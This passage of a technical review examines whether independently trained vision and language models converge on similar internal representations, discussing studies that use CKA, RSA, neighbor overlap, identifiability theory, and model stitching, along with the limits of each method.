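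Even the coarse trend may be leveling off. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line relating ability to neighbor overlap in 19 language models from the original study, then tested how well it predicted 36 newer ones. They report $R^2$, which is positive if the line predicts the newer models better than those models' average does, and negative if it predicts them worse.

| Measure of ability | $R^2$, original models | $R^2$, newer models |
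|---|---|---|
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (everyday inference) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logical reasoning) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The newer models that did better on the last four tests did not agree more with DINOv2. Further training on instructions or reasoning does not explain this, since newer models without that training also departed from the trend. Calibrated RSA and CKA gave negative values on all six measures.

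The result is weaker evidence against convergence than it may appear. On three of the four reasoning and knowledge tests, the line already fitted the original models poorly. Koepke and colleagues also used the same four sizes of DINOv2 as the vision models throughout. If those vision models limit the agreement, a better language model cannot raise it, and a fair test would improve the vision and language models together.

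### Changing the meaning of the sentences

An agreement score over ordinary text does not show which properties of the sentences the models agree on. Wu and Khosla's counterfactual RSA tests this by altering the sentences given to only one of the models.

1. In model A, compute the distance between every two original sentences.
2. In model B, compute the distance from each original sentence to the altered version of every other sentence.
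3. Correlate the ranks of the two sets of distances.

If the alteration does not change model B's representations of the sentences, the result is the same as in ordinary RSA. A large drop means the agreement depended on something the alteration changed. Wu and Khosla used 750 sentence pairs for each of four alterations. Three of them barely changed the result: reversing the order of two sentences, changing the structure of a clause, and swapping roles, as when "The president advised the doctor" becomes "The doctor advised the president".

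Changes of logical scope, such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle", lowered RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. Wu and Khosla suggest that the shared arrangement follows the logical interpretation as well as the words. A simpler explanation is that this change replaces words, whereas swapping the president and the doctor keeps them all. Two results suggest that wording is not the whole explanation. In a separate test, paraphrasing every sentence for one model lowered RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44. The effect of logical scope was also smallest in the first layer, where representations are closest to the individual words, and grew toward the middle of the network.

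The drop in agreement may also depend on how prominent negation is in the test set. If the set mixes negated and affirmative sentences and both models keep the two kinds apart, reversing the negation moves every altered sentence into the other group and changes much of the table of distances. Swapping two roles may move a sentence only slightly. Wu and Khosla caution that an alteration can change several properties at once, so the test does not identify a single cause.

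Because swapping roles has only a small effect, RSA can hardly reveal whether two models represent who advised whom in the same way. The models may still encode this information along a direction with little variance.

Some of the agreement does not require meaning. When Wu and Khosla gave both models the same lists of invented words, which had neither meaning nor grammar, RSA was still 0.31. It was 0.38 for lists of real words and about 0.48 for sentences with one invented word. Because both models receive the same strings of letters, similarities in spelling and length may produce agreement between language models, as similarities between pixels do for random image networks.

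## Why do independently trained models come to agree?

Huh and colleagues attribute agreement between models to the world that the training data describe. But the language models in their main experiment also all learned to predict the next word fragment, use the transformer architecture, and learned from overlapping web text. Any of these similarities could produce agreement, and the cause affects what the agreement shows. If two models place Paris near Lyon because both learned from the same encyclopedia article, their agreement adds no evidence about France beyond the article itself.

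An agreement score cannot separate these causes, because it is computed only from two matrices of activations, and very different training histories could produce the same matrices. Comparing many existing models helps only a little, since the more capable ones usually have both more parameters and more training data, and larger collections of web text are more likely to overlap. To find the cause, researchers either train models while varying one factor at a time, or prove which factor determines the outcome in a simplified model.

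### Shared data and shared tasks

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied the overlap between models' training data and the overlap between their tasks, then measured how much the models agreed. The images in one of their datasets, ColorShapeDigit800K, combine colors, shapes and digits, so two models can train on the same images but classify them by different attributes.

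The 2026 version of *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that models tended to agree more when they shared more data or more of the task. The effect was clear in image and text classifiers but weaker in models that generate text. Since the main evidence for convergence between images and text comes from models that generate text, the classifier results may overstate how much of that convergence comes from shared data and tasks.

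Two datasets can also come from the same source without sharing any examples. The two halves of a photograph collection, for example, reflect the same photographers' habits and choice of subjects. Agreement between models trained on separate halves would show that models can agree without training on the same images, but it could still result from those shared habits and subjects.

The training objective also matters. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) examines whether pairs of vision models that agree more than other pairs on one set of test images also do so on another. This held better for models trained without labels than for image classifiers or models trained on images with text. A ranking of models by agreement may therefore change with the test images, and how much it changes may depend on the objective.

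### Information that two modalities share

If a caption omits something that a photograph shows, a text model can't learn it from the caption. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tested how such gaps limit agreement. They built artificial data with two modalities that shared some features and each had some of their own. A fixed number of features determined the label, and the researchers varied how many of those were unique to one modality. They trained a separate encoder on each modality to predict the label, then measured CKA between the two encoders. They also passed the second modality through a random-looking but invertible nonlinear network to make it differ in form from the first.

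As more of the label depended on unique features, the highest CKA that any pair of encoders reached fell. A simple case shows why. Suppose each model represents $r$ shared features and $u$ features of its own, all uncorrelated and with equal variance. With many inputs,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{r}{r+u}$$

so CKA is 0.5 when half of each model's features are its own. The models could raise it by dropping those features, but they would then predict the label less well.

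Deeper encoders agreed more with the encoder of the first modality when most of the relevant features were shared, presumably because the added layers could undo the nonlinear transformation. When most were unique, depth still improved predictions but barely affected agreement.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues then returned to the original study's Wikipedia images and captions, deleting some characters from the captions and replacing some pixels with noise. Neighbor overlap between DINOv2 and the language models fell. With 5 percent of the data altered, better language models agreed more with DINOv2, but this relation disappeared at 25 percent. The result is less informative than the one on artificial data because the models were already trained. Deleting characters removes information that the captions share with the images, but it also produces misspellings, which may themselves make the language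 models handle the text badly.

On existing datasets, the relation between agreement and accuracy depended on the task. When the task was to recognize a digit that either an image or a spoken recording could identify, agreement and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 for the image models and 0.97 for the audio models. When the task was to judge emotions in the MOSEI videos, all the correlations were negative, between −0.15 and −0.37. Training models to agree across modalities could therefore remove information that the task needs.

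### Noise and sample size

Two models may also disagree because each has fitted the accidents of its own training data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, derive the size of this effect for a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. The network has to learn a rule $y = w^* \cdot x + \epsilon$ from $n$ examples with $d$ input features, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. Let SNR be the variance of the entries of $w^*$ divided by the variance of the noise, and let $\alpha = n/d$. If two such networks start from small weights and train on separate examples of the same rule, the correlation between their representations is

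$$\rho = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR} + \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}} & \text{if } \alpha > 1 \\[3ex] \dfrac{\alpha\,\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \text{if } \alpha < 1 \end{cases}$$

The table gives some values of $\rho$.

| Examples per input feature, $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | near 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR = 10 | 0.42 | 0.45 | near 0 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
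| SNR = 1 | 0.17 | 0.08 | near 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Less noise always raises agreement, but more data can lower it. Near $\alpha = 1$, the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly. The training inputs hardly vary along some directions, so fitting the noise there takes very large weights, which differ between the two networks. Umar and Laio observed the same dip in agreement for nonlinear networks and for image classifiers, where wrong labels acted as the noise.

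Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy in this model. At an SNR of 10, agreement is slightly higher at $\alpha = 0.9$ than at 0.5, but so is the error on new inputs. By the standard formula for this kind of regression, the error is 1.0 times the signal variance at 0.9 and 0.6 times at 0.5, so at 0.9 the network does no better than one that always outputs zero. The linear model's representations vary along only one direction, so the model cannot show how a richer arrangement of inputs converges.

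Word frequency offers a test of sampling error's role in language models, because rare words appear less often in their training data. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and similar uses. Neighbor overlap was lower for rarer words, and the drop was roughly in line with $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency. Sampling error would produce this pattern, but rare words differ from common ones in other ways that could also lower overlap. Many are names or technical terms, and language models often split them into several fragments.

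Bangachev and colleagues also propose an explanation of what the models share once the noise is gone. In their account, each object has a short list of attributes. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is a tourist attraction and a piece of transport infrastructure. A model represents an object by adding up one direction for each attribute. The list is the same for every model, but the directions and their strengths depend on the architecture and training. Objects that share many attributes then become neighbors in every good model, though the distances between them can differ, which would explain the Aristotelian pattern.

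To support this, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The rewritten representations of image and text models often agreed more than the originals did. This fits the account, but some of the gain may come from applying the same kind of rewriting to both models.

### Equal outputs and equal representations

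Another explanation needs no assumption about the world or the training data. It comes from identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's outputs determine its inner workings. Many language models and classifiers compute the probability of an output $y$, such as the next word fragment or a label, from a representation $f(x)$ of the input and a vector $g(y)$ for each output:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x) \cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x) \cdot g(y')}}$$

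Roeder and colleagues showed in 2021 that two models of this form with identical output probabilities have representations that are equal up to a linear map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate the theorem, and its proof is short. Choose one output $y_0$ for reference. The denominators cancel in the ratio of two probabilities, so

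$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$$

If a second model with representation $f'$ has the same probabilities, the right-hand side is the same for both models. Let $M$ be the number of dimensions of the representation. With $M$ outputs whose difference vectors $g(y) - g(y_0)$ are linearly independent, one can collect these vectors in a matrix $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. Then $L^{\top} f(x) = L'^{\top} f'(x)$, and solving for $f(x)$ gives

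$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = L^{-\top} L'^{\top}$$

The theorem's diversity condition requires that neither the representations nor the output vectors fit into a lower-dimensional space. A model can meet this condition only if it has more than $M$ possible outputs. The language model GPT-2 easily has enough, since it chooses among about 50,000 word fragments and its representations have at most a few thousand dimensions, but an image classifier with ten labels may not.

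A fitted linear map between two such models would have an $R^2$ of 1, whatever data the models learned from. CKA and neighbor overlap could still be low, because the map may stretch some directions much more than others. The theorem covers only the last representation before the output, in models with the same possible outputs and the same $M$, so it does not explain agreement between an image model and a text model.

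Trained models never have exactly equal outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar representations. They measure the difference in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities and is 0 when those probabilities are identical. Two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have representations that are far from any linear match.

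An example with four labels and a two-dimensional representation illustrates their construction. Each label has a vector of length 10, and the four vectors point north, east, south and west. Each image's representation has length 1 and points in the same direction as its correct label's vector.

| Direction | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | cat | dog | truck | car |
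| Second model | cat | truck | dog | car |

Both models give the correct label a probability of about 0.9999. They differ only in the tiny probabilities they give the wrong labels, such as whether "dog" or "truck" is more likely for a cat, and the KL divergence is about 0.0005. Yet no linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. The best linear map explains half of the variance, and CKA is also 0.5. Longer label vectors would bring the divergence closer to zero without changing any representation. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, stayed at or below 0.001.

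Something similar happened in real training, where two image classifiers with two-dimensional representations had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but arranged their labels differently. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other, and the average canonical correlation was 0.55. The KL divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1, which is not small, so the example shows that equally good models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly equal outputs can. A two-dimensional representation also forces the labels into a ring, where their order matters. In a fully collapsed classifier with ten labels and nine or more dimensions, all labels are equally far apart, so swapping two of them amounts to a rotation.

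In another experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, on an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs, wider networks agreed more. They also define a stricter distance between output distributions that gives weight to the log probabilities of unlikely outputs, and prove that models close by this measure do have similar representations. Their trained image classifiers were too far apart for the guarantee to apply. Language models may have an advantage here because text often has several plausible continuations, so training constrains more than the top answer.

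### How training chooses among equivalent solutions

When many representations serve the task equally well, the training procedure determines which one a model learns. Shi and colleagues prove this for a linear autoencoder, which encodes an input $x$ as $Ex$ and reconstructs it as $WEx$. As in Social-JEPA, one can change the coordinates of the representation and adjust the next part of the network to keep the output the same.

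The argument is easiest to follow with a single number in each matrix. The reconstruction is perfect whenever $we = 1$, so $e = 1, w = 1$ and $e = 2, w = 0.5$ are equally good. Under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, the changes in $e$ and $w$ balance so that $e^2 - w^2$ keeps its initial value $c$. Combining the two equations gives

$$e^2 = \frac{c + \sqrt{c^2 + 4}}{2}$$

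The data do not appear in this formula. Suppose the inputs vary equally along two directions, and one run starts with $c = 3$ along the first and $c = -3$ along the second. This run multiplies the variance by 3.3 along the first direction and by 0.3 along the second. A run with the two starting values swapped does the reverse. The CKA between the two runs is $2/11$, or 0.18, however much data they train on.

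Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes this dependence on the starting values because it favors solutions in which the two matrices have equal strength. In simulations without it, none of 48 pairs of runs met Shi and colleagues' criteria for agreement on neighbors, distances or CKA at any sample size. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably on all three from 4,096 examples. More realistic networks trained on images depended less on their starting values than predicted. Even without weight decay, all 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images agreed on neighbors.

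*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion for deep linear networks. It explains a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) that training drives two such networks to the same representation up to a rotation, even if they differ in size, data and starting weights. The results are compatible because the training procedures differ. This theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses a random part of the data. Its finite, noisy steps do not preserve the initial imbalance between layers, and they favor particular solutions among the many that fit the data best. Most of those solutions do not agree with one another, so the agreement comes from the training procedure rather than the data alone.

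However, the theorem implies that every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, which is too strong to describe real networks. Bangachev and colleagues object that such a network is equivalent to one with a single layer. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA can distinguish corresponding layers from the rest in real image classifiers. Ziyin and Chuang themselves list at least six ways agreement can break down.

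The choice of objective can also leave a lasting difference. Shi and colleagues consider two contrastive losses, InfoNCE and a spectral loss, in an idealized setting with a finite set of inputs. Training pairs are likelier to contain similar inputs, to a degree set by a parameter $t$. With enough data, if the InfoNCE model puts two inputs at squared distance $D$, the spectral model puts them at

$$g(D) = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

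This function always rises, so both models rank all distances in the same order and agree on every neighbor. But it flattens out, which compresses long distances. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 0.1 and 2 become 0.19 and 1.73, so their ratio falls from 20 to about 9. With unlimited data, neighbor overlap therefore reaches 1, but CKA stays below 1.

In simulations, models needed a lot of data to agree exactly on the order of distances. None of 96 pairs of models ranked the distances among eight test inputs identically after 268 million examples, but 94 did after 17 billion. The theorem shows how models could converge on neighbors without converging on distances, as in the Aristotelian hypothesis. It doesn't explain the mismatch between today's vision and language models, because a rising curve relating one model's distances to the other's accounts for almost none of that mismatch.

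### Hard tasks and minimal networks

The most ambitious case for expecting convergence comes from neuroscience, where networks trained on practical tasks often predict brain activity. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) starts from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. This fits Huh and colleagues' observation that vision models able to handle more tasks agreed more with one another.

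Yamins and Nayebi distinguish weak alignment, in which an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) relates two layers, from strong alignment, in which individual neurons match up to scale. Their first theorem gives conditions under which weak alignment implies strong alignment. In many networks, a neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ and outputs $\max(0, z)$, which has a kink at zero, where it changes from flat to rising. An affine map cannot create or remove a kink. If affine maps relate two networks both before and after this step, the kinks in one network must line up with the kinks in the other, so their neurons must match up to scale.

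The argument applies only to neurons that the task uses, meaning that some inputs fall on each side of the kink and later layers depend on the result. Let $m$ be the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of the given design can solve the task, and $d$ the number of neurons in the layer. Then

$$\text{share of neurons that match} \ge \frac{m}{d}$$

If a task needs at least $m = 80$ used neurons and the layer has 100, at least 80 percent match. Here $m$ defines the task's difficulty. Finding $m$ for a real task would require knowing the smallest network that solves it.

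A second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the final layer. If both networks are minimal, meaning that no layer contains redundant neurons, alignment spreads backward one layer at a time, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering. The identifiability theorem could supply that final-layer alignment, since equal output probabilities imply a linear map between final representations. But the example with four labels shows that nearly equal probabilities may not imply such a map. An approximate version of zippering covers networks whose final layers are only nearly aligned, but its guarantee can weaken quickly. If each step backward can at most double the mismatch, the squared mismatch can grow by a factor of 1,024 over five layers.

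Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. This claim depends heavily on the assumption of minimality, but engineers routinely remove many neurons from trained networks with little loss of accuracy, which suggests these networks are far from minimal. The theorem also allows exceptions for a vanishingly small set of possible weights, and training might lead networks toward that set. Yamins and Nayebi leave both questions to future work.

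Even where the theory holds, the usual scores may not show the agreement it predicts. Suppose two networks have the same two uncorrelated neurons, with equal variance, but one contains ten copies of the first neuron. Every distinct neuron has a match and a linear map fits perfectly, yet CKA falls from 1 to 0.77. RSA is sensitive to copies too, so Yamins and Nayebi propose removing redundancy before computing either score. For transformers, their theory predicts matching neurons only inside each layer's processing steps. It predicts only a linear match in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

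## Do models that agree internally compute in the same way?

Yamins and Nayebi's theorems apply only to neurons that the rest of the network uses, but agreement scores also include directions that later layers don't use. Two models can therefore match closely in ways that hardly affect their outputs. They can also differ in small details that their outputs depend on, as the two models of six inputs do.

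People can mean three things when they say that a representation contains some information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The information is present if the activations determine the tense, however complicated the rule for recovering it. It is decodable if a simple probe, usually a linear classifier trained on the activations, can recover it. The model uses it if changing the part of the activations that carries the tense changes the output accordingly.

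A computation can use information that is very hard to decode. With homomorphic encryption, for example, a computer calculates with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an extreme case of computation that patterns of activity do not reveal. Information can also be decodable without any learning. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports decoding a simple property of the inputs from an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy. Researchers should therefore interpret a pattern of activity as representing something only if they can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and can change the system's behavior in the expected way by altering the pattern.

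### Simple properties dominate the scores

The 2024 experiments by Lampinen and colleagues show that a property's share of a representation can differ greatly from its role in the computation. They trained a small network on lists of 32 binary numbers. One output had to give the value of a single number, which is easy, and another had to indicate whether the sum of four others was odd, which is much harder. The trained network did both perfectly on new lists. Yet in the last layer before the outputs, the easy property explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent.

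To check that the network used both properties, they computed the difference between its representations of lists with and without each property, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Moving along the easy direction reversed all the easy answers and none of the hard ones. Moving along the hard direction did the opposite, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the hard answers took smaller changes, because the hard property took up less of the space.

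CKA gives more weight to directions with high variance, so it mainly reflects the easy property. RSA with straight-line distances has a similar bias. In some comparisons, two networks that both computed hard properties looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports a related problem in the language model BERT. Almost all the components of a layer's representation had to be deleted before CKA showed a larger difference than it shows between two training runs.

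Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning, and training on the hard property first reduced it. Networks can also compute hard properties in more ways than easy ones. To tell whether exactly one of two numbers is 1, a network can check for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate activations, so low agreement on a hard property may reflect a real difference in computation.

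The bias has no simple correction because it sometimes favors a harder property. When image networks had to identify the color, texture and shape of a single object, color dominated in ordinary convolutional networks. In residual networks, whose layers add their outputs to a running total, shape dominated even though it was the slowest to learn.

### Sixteen language models and 800 problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models that agree internally also reason alike. They gave 16 instruction-tuned models, from 8 families and with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 200 problems from each of GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). They recorded the activations in every layer at the last position of the prompt, before the model generated anything.

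For their main results, Usama and Chang averaged linear CKA over the 91 pairs of 14 models, and they kept the two largest models for a separate check. They sorted the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. They also divided each model's layers at what they call the decision point, where a linear probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly.

| Comparison | Mean CKA |
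|---|---|
| Hard problems, solved by 0 to 4 models | 0.897 |
| Easy problems, solved by 10 to 14 models | 0.830 |
| Layers before the decision point | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision point | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |

Agreement was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 on TruthfulQA, but by only 0.007 on HellaSwag. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that this is because few methods solve an arithmetic problem, so successful models have to work alike. In the two largest models, overall agreement was still higher on hard problems (0.901) than on easy ones (0.839). The difference was larger in four models without instruction tuning, where CKA was 0.962 on problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on those that all four solved.

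To find out whether models share information about correctness, the researchers trained a probe on one model to predict that model's success, then applied it to another model. The probe predicted the second model's success correctly 66 percent of the time. Removing the most predictive directions from a model's activations changed 1.5 percent of its answers in one test and 5.5 percent in a larger one. The researchers conclude that the models share a way of processing inputs but not a way of reasoning, and that the shared information about correctness has little effect on answers.

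### How much of the study survives?

Raw CKA may have a high chance baseline here, because the layers have well over a thousand neurons while the hard set has only 201 problems and the easy set 224. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates this effect with random matrices. Usama and Chang cite centering as a safeguard, but CKA already includes it. Their second safeguard, neighbor overlap, is better because its chance level is no more than about 0.05 in either set. Overlap was also higher on hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584 on easy ones.

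The mixture of subjects is a more serious problem. If the hard set mixes mathematics and everyday situations more evenly than the easy set, agreement could rise just because all the models may separate the two subjects. Comparisons within one collection avoid this problem, but only two of the four clearly support the claim that models agree more where they fail. The four comparisons also average only about 50 hard problems each, which raises the chance baseline.

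Usama and Chang attribute the pattern to attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a text. In six models, attention was more spread out on harder problems (correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value), which might make the models' representations more alike. But a longer prompt gives attention more positions to spread over, so problem length could also produce these correlations.

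The drop after the decision point exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs, but this conflicts with another result in the same paper, a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. The two figures may come from different sets of layers, but Usama and Chang do not reconcile them. All the activations come from the end of the prompt, so the layers after the decision point do not correspond to the writing of an answer. The drop may therefore show that later layers differ between models as they prepare the next word fragment, but it is little evidence about the steps of reasoning that follow.

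Usama and Chang attribute the CKA of 0.000 at the first layer to differences in how models split text into fragments, but it probably comes from the choice of position. If every prompt ends with the same fragment, the first layer produces the same vector at that position for every problem. CKA is undefined under such complete collapse, and software may report it as zero.

The evidence about correctness is the weakest. Always predicting the more common outcome is right 62.9 percent of the time, so the probe's 66 percent is only about 3 points better. The probe may not detect correctness at all, only which collection a problem comes from. For example, if a model solves 80 percent of the problems in two collections and 40 percent in the other two, always predicting success is right 60 percent of the time, while a probe that recognizes only the collection can be right 70 percent of the time.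 Usama and Chang also do not describe how they applied a probe from one model to another whose layers have a different width.

The removal tests have similar gaps. The 1.5 percent figure comes from the only five problems that all 14 models solved, so it may amount to a single changed answer. The 5.5 percent figure comes from eight models with 60 to 100 problems each, and Usama and Chang report no comparison with removing random directions. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) recommends such a control because any change to the activations can disrupt a model. A model can also work out an answer without representing whether it will be right, so removing that information could leave the answer unchanged even if the models solve the problem in the same way.

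The comparison with untrained models is more useful, but hard to interpret. Usama and Chang infer that much of the agreement comes from architecture and that training drives models apart. Their neighbor overlap scores support this, at 0.592 for untrained pairs and 0.435 for trained ones. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) also reports lower CKA after training in one pair of models, at about 0.01 compared with 0.8 before. But neighbor overlap in that pair was higher after training, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 before. A few extreme activations in the trained models may have distorted CKA. Training may also replace agreement on surface features, such as the length of a prompt, with agreement on its content. In that case, a lower score would not mean that the models share less of what they learned.

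Raw CKA near 0.9 is not evidence of learned agreement when untrained models score 0.864. High agreement also does not indicate that models are solving the problems correctly. The study does not establish that the models reason differently or that they leave shared information unused.

### One function, many representations

A mathematical result in *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives firmer evidence that models can agree internally and still compute differently. The paper studies networks with two layers of weights, which turn an input $x$ into a representation $W_1 x$ and an output $W_2 W_1 x$. As with the linear autoencoder, one can stretch the representation almost arbitrarily by changing $W_1$ and keep every output the same by undoing the change in $W_2$. One can also keep $W_1$ and change only $W_2$. The original and changed networks then have identical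 representations, so every agreement score between them is perfect, even though they compute different outputs.

Braun and colleagues derived every solution with the lowest training error and found that only some kinds have a fixed Gram matrix. When they moved at random among solutions without a fixed Gram matrix, RSA scores fluctuated even though the networks' outputs on the training data did not change. How well a fitted linear map worked depended more on the kind of solution than on whether the two networks performed the same task.

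They also tested the idea with a nonlinear network that had 1,024 hidden neurons and was trained to classify handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until the hidden neurons' activations for 1,024 images, displayed as a picture, resembled two elephants. The network's predicted labels on the training set stayed the same. This does not contradict the identifiability theorem, which requires equal output probabilities and more than ten possible outputs.

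Ordinary training does not produce elephants, and Braun and colleagues offer a reason. Take the autoencoder with a single number in each matrix again, where $w_2w_1 = 1$. If independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs both weights, and the input has variance 1, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \sigma^4$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the error is about 0.02 when both weights are 1, but about 1 when they are 10 and 0.1. In the general case, the training data completely determine the Gram matrix of the solutions most robust to noise in the weights. Neither robustness to noise in the inputs nor accuracy on new data has this effect.

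Representational agreement may thus indicate that two networks learned similarly economical solutions, which weight decay also encourages. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formal setting in which similar representations can indicate that one explanation of the inner workings fits both networks. These results make agreement informative, but only under assumptions that measuring agreement does not test.

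In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give an example that does not involve distorting a trained network. They compared small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the center and returns the pixel's color. The picture therefore shows the network's behavior on all its inputs, and one can also draw each hidden neuron's activity as a picture.

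Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that drew visually identical pictures of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and a program produced variations of the underlying networks. The second had the same architecture, but the researchers started it from random weights and trained it with gradient descent to reproduce the skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry did not appear until the output.

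Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing weights in the trained network distorted the picture without any recognizable pattern. To check whether the trained network was just as orderly along directions other than single neurons, Kumar and colleagues also plotted principal components and changed the weights in random directions. The results were much the same.

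The networks had very different histories, however. Picbreeder's users built the skull from earlier pictures and could select networks whose variations looked interesting. The training program rewarded only the right color at each pixel. Kumar and colleagues show the same contrast for two other pictures, but it is still a hypothesis that large models have similarly disordered representations.

### Joining two networks

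Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. A small trainable layer, called the stitch, connects the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. Training adjusts only the stitch, which is usually limited to a linear map plus a shift. When the combined network is about as accurate as the receiver, researchers have often concluded that the two networks contain similar information at that depth.

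Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show why this does not follow. They trained a sender network on plain patches of color and a receiver network on gray handwritten digits, with ten classes each. They then trained the stitch to match each color with a digit class. The combined network classified the colors with 100 percent accuracy, compared with the receiver's 99 percent on digits, although the sender's inputs contained no digits.

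They also replaced the sender with random numbers, drawing a random vector for each class and making noisy copies of it. The stitch could connect these clusters to trained networks, including one that classified ImageNet photographs. The table shows how accuracy, in percent, varied with where they joined the networks in three of their tests. The last column gives the receiver's accuracy on its own task.

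| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Random clusters into ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet with altered textures into ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

Clustering explains these successes. If the ten class averages span nine dimensions, a linear map plus a shift can send them to any ten points, so it can send each of the sender's clusters to a point where the receiver assigns the desired label. This works even if the clusters have nothing in common with the receiver's images. When Smith and colleagues added more noise so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. A fully collapsed classifier has the tight clusters that make stitching easiest.

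Failure is also hard to interpret. Random clusters failed before the first block of the ImageNet model, perhaps because the stitch could not produce a suitable input there, or because 20 rounds of training were not enough. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that stitches trained only for accuracy can give the receiver activations unlike any it normally produces. With such stitches, a layer can even appear more similar to a different layer than to itself. Training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's usual activations avoids much of this problem.

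*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) proposes a stricter test. For each training photograph, the researchers adjust an image of random noise until the sender gives it almost the same representation as the photograph. They then train the stitch on the adjusted noise, using the receiver's response to that noise as the target, and test the combined network on ordinary photographs. If the receiver also responds to the noise much as it does to the photograph, the stitch can learn the right responses. If the two networks ignore different features of an image, the targets are wrong and agreement falls.

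In one experiment, the sender had learned to classify photographs by colored pixels that revealed the class, while the receiver had learned from ordinary photographs. Standard stitching showed high agreement in the deep layers, but under the stricter test agreement quickly fell to chance. But agreement also fell somewhat when two networks differed only in their starting weights. The adjusted noise looks unlike any natural photograph, so the test may detect differences that never matter on real images. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

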